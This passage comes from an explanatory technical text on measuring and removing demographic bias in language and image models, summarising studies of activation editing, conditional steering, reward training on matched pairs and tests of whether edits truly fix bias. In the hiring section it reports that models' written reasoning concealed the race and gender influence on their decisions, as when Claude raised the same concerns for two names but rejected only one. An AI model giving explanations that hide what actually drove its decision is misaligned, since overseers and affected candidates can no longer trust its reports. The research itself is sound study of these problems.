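Steering leaves the gap unchanged because it shifts both candidates' scores by the same amount, although the gap could change somewhat in a real model, where later layers aren't linear. In this example, steering also makes the answers differ, since B now gets a No. Ablation closes the gap, but both candidates get a No. Affine editing closes the gap and keeps the average score.

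Steering could close the gap if the investigator knew each candidate's group and steered the model by a different amount for each group. The right amounts would also depend on the model version. Gao and colleagues found a race gap of 0.61 points in a 2024 OpenAI model, in the opposite direction from the 2023 model's gap, so a correction tuned to the 2023 model would have widened the gap in the 2024 model.

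Matching the groups' average activations may not be enough, because the activations can still differ in spread. *Representation Surgery* (2024) derives one edit that matches the averages and another that also matches the covariances, which describe this spread. It proves that the second edit removes, on average, the tendency of activations to cluster by an attribute such as gender.

A sensible neutral value also can't make up for a poor direction. In a forum post about GPT-J, Fabien, who worked at SaferAI, learned a gender direction from simple sentences such as "She took", which calls for "her", and "He took", which calls for "his", then set activations to their median along that direction. In patching tests, the direction also worked on harder sentences, such as "Her favorite color is", and in French. But according to a later note on the post, ablating the gender direction did not consistently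 reduce bias on standard benchmarks.

### Where to edit

In the hiring example, three heads in layers 12 to 14 carry much of the name's effect to the final position. Editing only the final position at layer 10 would miss their contribution, which arrives later. Editing the name's position at layer 10 would intercept the signal before the heads read it, but would miss any copy that had already reached other words. Editing the final position at layer 15 would act on whatever had arrived along the direction, though by then the signal may have mixed with the model's overall assessment of the candidate.

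Editing every layer and position doesn't require knowing how demographic information travels through the model, but it changes far more of the computation than a targeted edit. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tests a compromise that removes a projection in the last five layers. It calls this "activation patching", although the method copies nothing from one run to another. The paper also warns that reducing one bias can worsen others.

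The edit's strength can also vary. Affine editing adjusts to each activation, so it might move a projection of 2.4 by 0.4 but leave a projection of 2.0 unchanged. A conditional edit acts only when a test detects a problem.

### A broad edit on realistic hiring prompts

Karvonen and Marks tested affine editing on a task close to the hiring example. They took 111 real résumés for IT jobs and changed the names and pronouns to signal the candidate's race (Black or White) and gender (male or female). Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and the main results are averages over all four.

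With simple prompts, the race gap in interview rates stayed below 2 points in four open models. Adding text from Meta's careers page raised it to 11 points in Mistral Small 24B. The same text produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps reached 12 points and always favored Black and female candidates, even after Karvonen and Marks deleted the diversity language from Meta's text.

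Despite the bias, neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in the models' written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks also checked 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's demographics, and again found none. In one case, Claude accepted a résumé under the name "Tamika Williams" and rejected the same résumé under "Todd Baker". It raised the candidate's military background and the résumé's format as concerns in both explanations, but treated them as reasons to reject only for Baker.

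For the edit, Karvonen and Marks took race and gender directions from a separate set of synthetic scenarios. At each layer, they took the difference between the groups' average activations, over all token positions, and divided each coordinate by its standard deviation:

$$\tilde{d} = \frac{r_{+} - r_{-}}{\sigma + \epsilon} \qquad\qquad u = \frac{\tilde{d}}{\lVert \tilde{d} \rVert}$$

Here $r_{+}$ and $r_{-}$ are the groups' averages, $\sigma$ holds the standard deviations, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division keeps a few very large coordinates from dominating the direction. The intervention then moved the race and gender projections to their midpoints at every layer and token position.

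The edit usually brought the gaps below 1 point and always below 2.5. Ablation also worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral in early trials, but it damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers. Gemma-3 has unusually large activations, which may explain its sensitivity.

The edit also worked when the résumé signaled race only indirectly. Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership in an alumni network from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or Georgetown or Emory. The models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges. In this test and another that combined General Motors's culture text with strict selection, gaps reached 7.6 points without the edit and generally stayed below 2.5 with it. Because the edit was built to remove race, it should not have closed the gap if the main causes were prestige and region, which a college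 also signals.

The costs varied by model. MMLU measures general knowledge, and the last two columns show the average interview rate before and after the edit.

| Model | MMLU | Change | Interview rate, simple prompts | Interview rate, realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% → 79.82% | −0.10 | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% → 75.19% | −0.48 | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
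| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% → 76.18% | −1.11 | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% → 69.48% | −3.71 | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the last column mainly to correcting the bias. But the edit must also have made Gemma-3 12B more lenient, because its average rose by 13.5 points. Closing a 12-point race gap by raising one group to the other's rate would add only 6 points to the average, and closing an equally large gender gap the same way would add another 6.

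### What success without a location implies

Karvonen and Marks closed the gap without first finding the responsible heads or layers, so someone who only wants to remove a bias may not need to know where it is. The edit blocks the signal wherever it appears along the chosen directions. Its success suggests that those directions carry most of the effect, but gives little information about where the effect arises.

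Locating the effect may still be useful despite this result. Gemma-3 12B might have lost less than 3.71 points if the edit had been limited to a few layers or heads, but Karvonen and Marks did not test such an edit. A comparison with random directions would also help, since a broad edit can disturb a decision in many ways. In exploratory work, they traced the Yes-minus-No score back to features about a quarter of the way through the network. Models with more race and gender features among the influential ones seemed to show more bias later, but Karvonen and Marks had tested too few models to draw a conclusion.

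The edit also doesn't remove all information about the group from the activations. Suppose two groups' averages differ by (10, 1) and the coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 1. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation gives the direction (1, 1). The edit removes the part of the difference along that direction, (5.5, 5.5), and leaves (4.5, −4.5). A probe could still use that remaining difference to tell the groups apart from the edited activations.

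The study tested only Black and White candidates and only men and women. The prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, and the study did not simulate a full hiring process. It also did not test tasks where gender is relevant, such as answering questions about preeclampsia. An edit at every layer and position would act on those questions just as it does on résumés, and a small average loss on MMLU could hide a larger loss on them.

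### Steering only when a detector fires

In *FairSteer*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) steered models only when a classifier predicted a biased answer. They worked mainly with BBQ, a set of questions about social bias. In one question, a man and a woman are late for a meeting, and the model must say which of them was the secretary. The text doesn't include that information, so the right answer is "unknown".

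The method has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the last token's activation to predict whether the model will give an unbiased answer.
2. Build a steering vector $v$ from 110 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, but one ends with the stereotyped answer and the other with "unknown". The vector is the average difference between their activations.
3. When the predicted probability $p(h)$ of an unbiased answer is below 0.5, add the vector to the last token's activation at one middle layer.

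$$h' = \begin{cases} h + v & \text{if } p(h) < 0.5 \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The best layer was between 13 and 15 in all six models. These are the BBQ accuracies for four of them, without worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | No steering | Always steering | Steering when the detector fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 48.60% | 52.84% | 74.02% |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.00% | 62.21% | 90.22% |
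| Vicuna-7B | 41.33% | 55.48% | 65.38% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.22% | 59.76% | 73.43% |

For Llama-3-8B, constant steering gave the lowest bias score on ambiguous questions (0.71, compared with 1.46 for conditional steering and 13.62 without steering). It also lowered accuracy by 9 points, probably because the model answered "unknown" even when the text contained the answer.

The BBQ results are inflated because the classifier's training data came from the same questions that Li and colleagues used for testing. UNQOVER, a separate set of questions that leave out the information needed to answer them, is a better test. Accuracy on UNQOVER rose by 8 to 37 points, depending on the model. On CrowS-Pairs, the preference for stereotypical sentences fell by only 0.4 to 1.5 points.

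The intervention had little effect on other abilities. MMLU scores fell by at most 0.4 points, but the classifier's training data included MMLU questions labeled as unbiased, so it had been trained not to flag them. Results on two sets of science questions that were not in the training data are more convincing, and accuracy there changed by at most 0.2 points.

Li and colleagues also built a separate vector for each type of bias in Llama-2-13B. The vectors all had cosine similarities above 0.9 with one another, which they interpret as a shared representation of fairness. A simpler explanation is that every vector points from "choose one of the groups" to "choose unknown", since that is how the pairs used to build them differ. The hiring prompt has no "unknown" option, so such a vector might not help there. A detector would also work poorly, because a Yes for name A can only be recognized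 as biased by comparing it with the answer for name B.

### When the target is a balanced set of outputs

An image model that receives the prompt "a photo of a person" has to choose a gender, and either choice is acceptable. The problem arises when it nearly always makes the same one. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, therefore measured the distance between the target distribution $\bar{p}$ and the model's actual distribution $p$:

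$$\text{FD} = \lVert \bar{p} - p \rVert_2$$

If the target is half men and half women and the model draws 90% men, the fairness discrepancy (FD) is $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.4^2}$, or 0.57.

The researchers generated images from general prompts, labeled them with an external classifier, and trained probes to predict the labels from each layer's activations. They chose the two to four layers where the probes did best and steered along the probes' directions. For each batch of images, the method picks a gender at random and steers the whole batch toward it.

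In Stable Diffusion v1.5, the method lowered the discrepancy for gender from 0.564 to 0.087, roughly from a 90–10 split to 56–44. The discrepancy fell from 0.752 to 0.133 for age and from 0.558 to 0.266 for race. Image quality changed little. Because the method chooses one direction per batch, the images are balanced only across batches, so someone who asks for four images at once may get four women or four men.

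Zaleska and colleagues also compared narrow and broad edits directly. The prompt "a photo of the USA president" usually makes SDXL, a larger model, draw one of three recent presidents. They steered 100 images towards Barack Obama:

| Layers steered | Images changed to Obama | Similarity to the original image |
|---|---|---|
| 20 chosen with probes | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 random | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

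Editing every layer had the largest effect and did the most damage. Here, knowing where to edit reduced the damage, although a broad edit would have affected more images.

Random steering would be a poor fix for hiring because it could equalize the groups' interview rates while leaving each candidate's result to chance. A candidate's result should stay the same when the name changes.

### Training the model instead

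An operator can switch off a runtime edit for a medical question, but must build it into every system that runs the model. Training puts the change in the weights, and suitable examples can teach the model when group information matters. Training also takes more resources. Each training run in the study below took about 30 hours on three GPUs, whereas Li and colleagues needed only 110 pairs of prompts for their vector. Karvonen and Marks did not fine-tune a model on the data behind their directions, so their results don't show which approach generalizes better.

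Ordinary training can also create the problem. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, a paper from Meta, first trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 conversations that did not mention people, then applied GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, a separate reward model scored them, and training made the above-average answers more likely.

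After 1,000 steps, the model was more helpful but treated the groups less equally. The Yes-or-No gap grew on DiscrimEval, a set of high-stakes decisions, and the model did worse on questions where the groups should be treated equally.

The reward model was part of the cause. When the researchers gave it the same answer under both versions of a prompt, it scored the answer about 0.24 higher if the prompt said "white" instead of "black", or "male" instead of "female". GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, so this constant bonus cancels out. But answers also scored higher under the version of the prompt that had produced them, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. Training therefore rewarded the model for tailoring its answers to the group.

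### A reward for matched pairs

To counter this, the researchers trained on pairs of prompts that should get equivalent answers. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the two prompts, $y$ and $y'$ the model's answers to them, $r$ the reward, and $\tau$ a program that swaps the demographic words in an answer. Their best method compares both sets of answers under the same prompt:

$$\delta_x = \mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x, \tau(y'))]$$

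It computes $\delta_{x'}$ in the same way under the other prompt, and training tries to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_{x'}^2$$

Suppose that under the prompt about a woman, the answers written for her score 6 on average, and the answers written for a man score 8 after the program changes "he" to "she". Both scores use the same prompt, so the difference of −2 can't come from a bonus for one prompt. Training then strengthens the reward for good answers to the woman's prompt and weakens it for good answers to the man's. The gap could close partly because the man's answers get worse. The usual reward for helpfulness counteracts this, and scores on prompts that don't mention a person stayed close to those from ordinary GRPO.

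The researchers compared this method with ordinary GRPO and three other ways of matching the pairs. Three judge models rated whether the advice, tone and assumed ability would stay the same if the group changed, and whether the answer avoided irrelevant remarks about the group. The same-prompt method scored highest and ordinary GRPO lowest. The judges' agreement was only fair after correcting for chance, so the averages are more reliable than single ratings.

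Another method, which matched the model's next-word probabilities, did well on multiple-choice tests but failed in longer answers. When asked about the role of a "female change management executive", a model trained this way described a champion of gender inclusion. For the male version, it mostly listed ordinary management duties, a difference that a test with only Yes-or-No answers would not have shown.

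None of the methods kept the model as even-handed as it was before reinforcement learning. They only slowed the growth of the gaps.

### Training on cases where the group matters

Another model sorted the 2,582 pairs using a policy that the researchers had developed with experts. In 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, the demographic group should not affect the answer. In 379, such as requests for notable male or female filmmakers, it should. Either was acceptable in the remaining 466.

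In a further experiment, the researchers trained on the first two kinds but applied the matching reward only where the group should not matter. They scored the other kind on separate criteria, including whether the answer made good use of the group information. This score fell during training under ordinary GRPO but stayed near its starting level with the matching reward.

In mixed training, the same-prompt method improved written answers but did less well on fixed-choice questions. It produced fewer correct answers than ordinary GRPO on questions where the groups should be treated differently. The DiscrimEval gap also grew as much as it did under ordinary GRPO, so the method lost its advantage on the decisions that most resemble hiring.

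### Which intervention to try

The choice depends on access to the model, the task, and whether the task ever needs group information.

| Access and task | Need for group information | First thing to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs only | Never | Delete names and pronouns before the model reads them | Other details reveal the group |
| Prompts and outputs only | Sometimes | Delete them only for tasks that don't need them | Mixed requests are hard to sort |
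| Activations | Never | Affine editing | Lower accuracy or a shift in every decision |
| Activations | Sometimes | Affine editing, switched on by task | The edit runs on the wrong task |
| Weights and a training budget | Sometimes | Training on matched pairs, with a separate set where the group matters | Gaps persist in Yes-or-No decisions |
| A generator whose prompt leaves the group open | No fixed answer | Steering towards a balanced distribution | Balance only across many outputs |

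Deleting the name is the simplest way to remove its effect on hiring, and it needs no access to the model's internals, but colleges, languages and hobbies can still signal a group. Tan and colleagues found that asking for an explanation did not reliably reduce bias and may have increased it in some models. *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* considers users who can't train or edit a model. It shows that just adding versions of the input with the attribute changed doesn't guarantee fair treatment of each individual, and develops a more flexible causal criterion instead.

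If the investigator has access to activations, affine editing along a direction is a reasonable first choice because it needs less tuning than averaging a learned subspace or ablating features. The investigator can start with a narrow edit and widen it only as needed. For example, editing the output of the three heads might reduce the 0.60 gap to 0.25 without affecting other tasks, while editing every layer reduces it to 0.03 but lowers accuracy by two points. If paraphrases and same-group names shift the score by 0.05, the narrow edit isn't enough. The investigator could then try editing layers 10 through 16 before accepting the loss of accuracy from editing every layer.

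## Testing whether the behavior is fixed or only moved

Suppose an edit seems to have closed the gap in the hiring example. The investigator now tests it on 100 new pairs of prompts, each with one name from group A and one from group B. Here are invented results for two possible edits:

| | Before | Edit 1 | Edit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes for both names | 50 | 51 | 0 |
| Yes only for the group A name | 14 | 9 | 0 |
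| Yes only for the group B name | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| No for both names | 30 | 31 | 100 |
| Mean gap (points) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip rate | 20% | 18% | 0% |

Edit 1 removes the gap, but 18 people would still get a different answer under the other name. If paraphrasing the prompt flips only 4% of answers, the behavior is not fixed. Edit 2 scores perfectly on both measures because the model rejects everyone, as Gemma did in Nguyen and Tan's HIRING task.

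An edit can produce the first pattern by removing only the average gap between groups. Suppose a name from group A raises the score by 1.00 for engineering jobs and by 0.20 for nursing jobs, an average of 0.60. Subtracting 0.60 from every group A score leaves a gap of 0.40 in favor of group A in engineering and 0.40 in favor of group B in nursing. Splitting the results by job would reveal these gaps.

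One hundred pairs are also too few for a firm conclusion. McNemar's test gives 2.45 for the original split of 14 to 6, below the threshold of 3.84, while the same proportions in 1,000 pairs would give 31.2. Even zero flips in 100 pairs would be consistent with a true flip rate of about 3%. The investigator should decide in advance how far the flip rate may exceed the noise floor, perhaps by 2 points, and run enough pairs to rule out a larger excess.

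### Changed willingness to answer

An edit can lower a bias score by making the model answer less often. For BBQ's ambiguous questions, where "unknown" is correct, the score is

$$s_{\text{ambiguous}} = \text{answer rate} \times (2p - 1)$$

where the answer rate is the share of questions on which the model chooses something other than "unknown", and $p$ is the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. The part in parentheses is the model's lean, which is zero when stereotyped and opposite answers are equally common. A model that always chooses "unknown" scores zero however strong its lean would be if it answered. For clear questions, where the text contains the answer, the score is the lean alone.

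*Beyond Bias Scores* compared the two scores on 28,824 questions in 11 categories. In the main test, the researchers took the average difference between activations for stereotyped and opposite answers in Qwen2.5-7B, then subtracted the activations' projection on that direction at one layer. The ambiguous score fell in all 11 categories, but the clear score fell in only 8. The answer rate on ambiguous questions fell in all 11. Four categories show how differently the parts can behave (the lean is calculated from the published score and answer rate):

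| Category | Ambiguous score | Answer rate | Lean when answering | Clear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 0.373 → 0.020 | 89% → 54% | 0.42 → 0.04 | 0.065 → 0.019 |
| Age | 0.344 → 0.101 | 98% → 65% | 0.35 → 0.15 | 0.007 → 0.027 |
| Race | 0.076 → 0.017 | 91% → 90% | 0.08 → 0.02 | −0.023 → −0.051 |
| Religion | 0.075 → 0.072 | 85% → 49% | 0.09 → 0.15 | 0.017 → 0.075 |

For religion, the model answered far fewer questions, so the ambiguous score stayed almost the same even though the lean grew by two thirds. For socioeconomic status, most of the improvement came from a smaller lean. Across all 11 categories, the lower answer rate alone accounts for about 30% of the average fall in the ambiguous score. Some of the rest may come from a change in which questions the model still answers.

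A falling score is not always an improvement either, since a score below zero means the model leans against the stereotype. The clear score moved closer to zero in only four categories and further away in six, though several of these changes were tiny. Llama-3.2-3B overshot zero more noticeably. Its answer rate hardly changed in most categories, while its clear score fell in all six that the researchers tested. They regard this as a real change in preference, but the score ended further from zero in five of the six.

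The edit also made Qwen avoid questions it should have answered. In a sample from six categories, it changed the answer to "unknown" on 23.1% of ambiguous questions, where "unknown" is right, and on 20.8% of clear questions, where it is wrong. An instruction to abstain, without any edit, had a similar effect on ambiguous questions about age, raising the share of "unknown" answers from 2.1% to 23.4%.

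This setting was extreme. The researchers subtracted eight times the projection, when subtracting it once would have removed it, and MMLU accuracy fell from 54.5% to 31.8%. The answer rate explained more than half of the change in stereotyped answers in only 17% of 99 combinations of settings, and the median share explained was 4%. But ordinary training can have a similar effect. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) compared 30 models and found that instruction tuning mainly makes them abstain.

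In the hiring test, the investigator should count refusals and requests for more information as a third outcome, separately for each name. If the model answers Yes or No for one group and "I need more information" for the other, a gap calculated only from the Yes-or-No answers would not reflect that difference.

### Damage to other groups

An edit aimed at one kind of bias can make another worse. To find out how often this happens, *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* applied four methods to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters:

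- removing a bias direction at the second-to-last layer
- removing it at the last five layers
- changing some of the model's weights with a method called BiasEdit
- adding an instruction to avoid the bias

Each method targeted gender, profession, race and religion in turn, which made 160 edits. The researchers then tested every edit on all four categories with StereoSet, where a model scores a stereotyped, an opposite and an unrelated sentence. The main measure, ICAT, combines coherence and stereotyping:

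$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\text{SS},\ 100 - \text{SS})}{50}$$

LMS is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to the unrelated one. SS is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotyped sentence to the opposite one, so 50 is ideal.

The edits significantly improved ICAT for the category they targeted in 20.6% of cases, but significantly worsened it for other categories in 31.5% of cases. Edits against racial bias, for example, lowered the score by an average of 1.70 points for race and 3.20 for profession. BiasEdit reduced the preference for stereotypes in its target category most often, in 72.5% of runs, compared with 35% to 45% for the other methods. It may have had an advantage because it trained on StereoSet examples.

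ICAT can fall even when a model becomes less stereotyped, so these figures don't show that stereotyping got worse in 31.5% of cases. For example, a model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 has an ICAT of 72. If an edit brings SS to 55 but lowers LMS to 75, ICAT falls to 67.5. Some of the spillover may be a general loss of coherence, which was usually larger in the smaller models. The religion category also had only 78 questions, so one changed preference moves SS by 1.3 points. Publishing LMS and SS separately would make it easier to tell a loss of coherence from a new bias.

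An investigator who has closed a gap between Black and White candidates should repeat the test with other groups and with combinations of race and gender. If the model favored White men over Black men by 4 points and Black women over White women by 4 points, the two gaps would cancel when averaged across gender. The targeted bias can also get worse, as education bias did in one of Shan and Mueller's tests.

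### The same bias in another task

A model can pass a Yes-or-No test and still treat groups differently when it writes. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, fine-tuned three models on more than 12,000 examples from bias benchmarks. They then gave the models openings such as "My friend is a nurse" and labeled each continuation as female, male or neutral. Each profession's score was the share of female continuations minus the share of male ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score for electricians moved from −0.90 to −0.17.

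They also asked Llama for short reading texts for people learning English and for bedtime stories about the same professions. They measured bias across professions as the average distance of each profession's score from the overall average, corrected for models that write mostly about one gender. This measure fell from 0.28 to 0.08 in the reading texts but did not fall in the stories. Someone who checked only the short continuations and reading texts would have thought that the fine-tuning worked.

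In hiring, the same test could cover salary estimates, interview questions and written assessments. Each needs its own noise floor, because long texts vary more from run to run than a Yes or No answer.

### Equal decisions, different activations

Outputs can also be equal while the model still represents the groups differently inside. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) studied this in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* by giving Gemma-3-12B-IT 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair matched in income, credit score, loan and county, but one had a name associated with White people and the other a name associated with Black people. The model approved 27.27% of applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, 12 in favor of the White-associated name and 10 in favor of the Black-associated name.

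They then took the difference of means at the final token position in each layer, $\mu^{\ell}$, which points from White-associated to Black-associated names. Its length grew from almost zero to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then dropped to about 8 in the last. At layers 24 and 46, it was only about 1% of the typical size of the activations.

To test whether the difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added multiples of $\mu^{\ell}$ to the activations for 100 pairs of applications. There were four conditions:

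| Name and original decision | Direction of the push | Result in Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|
| White-associated, approved | Towards Black-associated names | Almost all 32 approvals became denials at the highest strength in layers 18 to 24 |
| Black-associated, approved | Towards White-associated names | Much weaker effect |
| White-associated, denied | Towards Black-associated names | Few changes to approval |
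| Black-associated, denied | Towards White-associated names | Few changes to approval |

The paper gives no figures for the last three conditions, and its description of the second is unclear. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model has a hidden bias that works mainly in one direction.

Much of the asymmetry could be explained more simply if moving towards Black-associated names just lowers the approval score. That push should then flip approved White applicants, and the opposite push should flip denied Black applicants. The other two conditions should produce no flips, because the push reinforces the original decision. The denied Black applicants didn't flip, but they may have been further from the threshold. For example, if a typical approval has a logit difference of 1 and a typical denial −5, a shift of 2 towards the opposite decision flips approvals but not denials. Comparing the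 shifts in the logit difference, instead of counting flips, would test this.

The pushes were also 5 to 40 times as large as the average difference from a real name swap. At layer 24, the largest was about 40% of the size of a typical activation. A real name swap might change the score by 0.02, which is too little to distinguish from noise. If the model responds in proportion, a push 40 times as large would change the score by 0.80, enough to flip many decisions.

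Two further tests also compare pushes of different sizes. Adding the vector from layer 46 at layer 24 flipped every White approval at a strength of only 10, which Tripathy and Buckmann take as evidence that the later layers amplify a signal relevant to the decision. But the vector from layer 46 is much longer, so the same multiplier gives a larger push. As a control, they used vectors from pairs of names associated with the same race. These flipped far fewer decisions, but they were also much shorter, so the pushes were not equal in size.

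The direction of the asymmetry didn't hold across models. In Qwen2.5-14B, the push worked best on applicants with Black-associated names, and in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the push made the output incoherent.

### Whether sensitivity to a push is bias

People who regard the sensitivity as bias can argue that equal outputs on one set of prompts are weak evidence of equal outputs on the next. Karvonen and Marks found hiring gaps that appeared only when they added realistic details. Tripathy and Buckmann themselves produced large gaps in mortgage approvals by rewording the instructions or by retraining a tiny part of the model. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) also argues that words alone can't precisely isolate abstract concepts such as gender and race, which is a reason to test them by changing activations.

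Hidden associations matter more when another system uses a model's activations directly. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) describes models that internally associate florists, nurses and preschool teachers with women but often label them male when their gender is unclear in the image. A search or recommendation system built on those activations would inherit the female association, even though the model's answers don't express it.

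However, applicants are affected by the model's decisions, which were equal in the mortgage test. No applicant's name pushes the activations 40 times as far as a name normally does. Sensitivity to such a push may also come from information the model needs for other tasks, or from qualities that overlap with the group direction. Retraining a model to discriminate is also weak evidence of hidden bias, since it mainly shows that the model can recognize the names and learn a new rule.

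The experiment by Bouchouchi and colleagues illustrates both arguments. Removing the gender direction from the original Llama model reduced its bias about professions from 0.44 to 0.08, so the model used that direction in ordinary writing. After fine-tuning, the internal associations were weaker but still above the level of random directions, and the biased stories show that they could still affect the model's writing. The researchers also brought the stereotypes back by asking for 1950s-style descriptions that reflected the gender roles of the time. This result is less persuasive, because a model that follows instructions should produce stereotypes when asked for them.

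An investigator should treat sensitivity to a push as a warning and run more tests with ordinary prompts. If they find a realistic prompt in which the name changes the decision, the edit has failed. If a thorough search finds none, the model has passed for the tested uses, but the investigator should still report the sensitivity and the size of the push needed to reveal it.

### Reasoning before answering

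Asking a model to reason step by step, known as chain-of-thought prompting, can change its answers without changing its weights. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also changes how models process gender. They used five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and four benchmarks on which the right answer was always "unknown".

Reasoning had an inconsistent effect on the answers. With reasoning, Llama-8B chose "unknown" on 76% of the BBQ questions, up from 43%, and Mistral-7B on 95%, up from 64%. But QwQ, a model trained to reason, fell from 85% to 68% on SocioEconomicQA, a set of questions about gender and economic status, and Qwen-7B fell from 82% to 75% on StereoSet.

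Pearman and colleagues then examined three Qwen models. Reasoning made attention to the stereotyped and opposite answers more balanced overall, but it didn't reliably weaken the clusters of heads that attended more to the stereotyped answer when the model chose it. Probes could usually predict from the activations whether the model would choose the stereotyped answer, the opposite one or "unknown", and reasoning had no consistent effect on how well they did. The researchers conclude that gender bias remains in the activations and that the correction is superficial.

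The probes support a weaker conclusion. They predicted the model's own choice, and a model's activations have to carry information about its upcoming answer whether or not it is biased. The attention scores have a similar weakness, because heads may attend more to whichever answer the model is about to pick. A more direct test would be to choose a gender direction in advance and measure it with and without reasoning, as Bouchouchi and colleagues did for fine-tuning.

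The models' written reasoning is a better argument for testing on new material. It contained explicitly biased statements only on SocioEconomicQA, which the paper describes as the one benchmark newer than all the models' training data. The models may have learned to be careful on familiar questions without becoming less biased in general.

### Information that survives an edit

An edit can remove the direction used to measure a bias but leave much of the same information elsewhere. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed this in *Lipstick on a Pig* with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. They tested two earlier debiasing methods. The first removed the projection of most words on a gender direction, and the second trained new vectors that concentrated gender in one number, which users could then drop.

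Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had the strongest female bias before debiasing and the 500 that had the strongest male bias, leaving out words such as "mother" that refer to gender by definition. They used a clustering algorithm, without giving it the labels, to sort the words into two groups. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others.

| Test | Direction removed | New vectors |
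|---|---|---|
| Groups that match the original gender bias | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on other words | 98.25% → 88.88% | 98.65% → 96.53% |

The methods changed each word's relation to "he" and "she" but left most relations between other words intact. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to male ones, but was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A system trained on these vectors could therefore still learn to treat stereotypically female words differently.

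Some of this structure comes from the words' ordinary meanings. The words with the strongest male bias included "rookie", "training camp" and "knee surgery", which would probably group together as sports terms even if the vectors contained no information about gender. Erasing everything that correlates with gender would also erase some of what the words mean.

### What linear erasure guarantees

Later methods make a precise promise about what they remove. *LEACE* (2023) edits activations so that they have zero covariance with the group label, which for two groups means that both have the same average activation. For an activation $x$, the edit is

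$$x' = x - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2} (x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The formula rescales the activations so that they have the same spread in every direction, uses $P$ to remove the direction in which the groups differ, and then undoes the rescaling.

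In the earlier example, where two groups' averages differed by (10, 1), affine editing left a difference of (4.5, −4.5). If the coordinates are uncorrelated, LEACE first divides by their standard deviations, which turns (10, 1) into (1, 1), then reduces the difference to (0, 0). *MidSteer* (2026) proves that ordinary ablation gives the same result as LEACE when the activations have zero mean and equal spread in every direction, conditions that real activations rarely meet.

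After this edit, no linear classifier can predict the group with a lower average loss than a constant guess, for standard convex losses. This property, called linear guardedness, means that any linear score has the same average in both groups. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that such a score can still rank members of the two groups differently. Suppose three people in group A score −1, −1 and 2, and three in group B all score 0. Both averages are zero, but a cutoff of −0.5 accepts everyone in group B and only one person in group A.

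Group information can also remain within subsets of the data. If group A scores 1 point higher than group B among strong candidates and 1 point lower among weak ones, the groups' overall averages can be equal even though group affects the score in both subsets. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasure over all the data from erasure within each level of the task.

The guarantee can also fail when there are more than two possible answers. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that a classifier's predictions can then reveal the erased attribute, even when each class has a linear score. Suppose group A's activations are at −1 and 1 and group B's are at 0. A model that sorts candidates into junior, middle and senior roles could assign the middle role to everyone in group B and nobody in group A. Later MLPs can make similar distinctions because they are not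 linear, and attention heads can bring in more information about the name from positions that the edit missed.

Leftover information doesn't necessarily affect the answer, just as the second number in the first toy model did not. If a probe can still detect the group after an edit, the investigator can copy the leftover difference from one name's edited run into the other's. If the answer doesn't change on a wide range of prompts, the model isn't using that information in this task. A new classifier trained on the activations might use it, so that classifier would need its own test.

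### A checklist for the edited model

Entirely removing a model's representation of a demographic group can make it worse at tasks that require that information, so the tests should include such tasks. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) found that suppressing the concept of race can make a model worse at detecting bias. For example, an edited hiring model might treat two names equally but fail to recognize racial discrimination in an employee's complaint.

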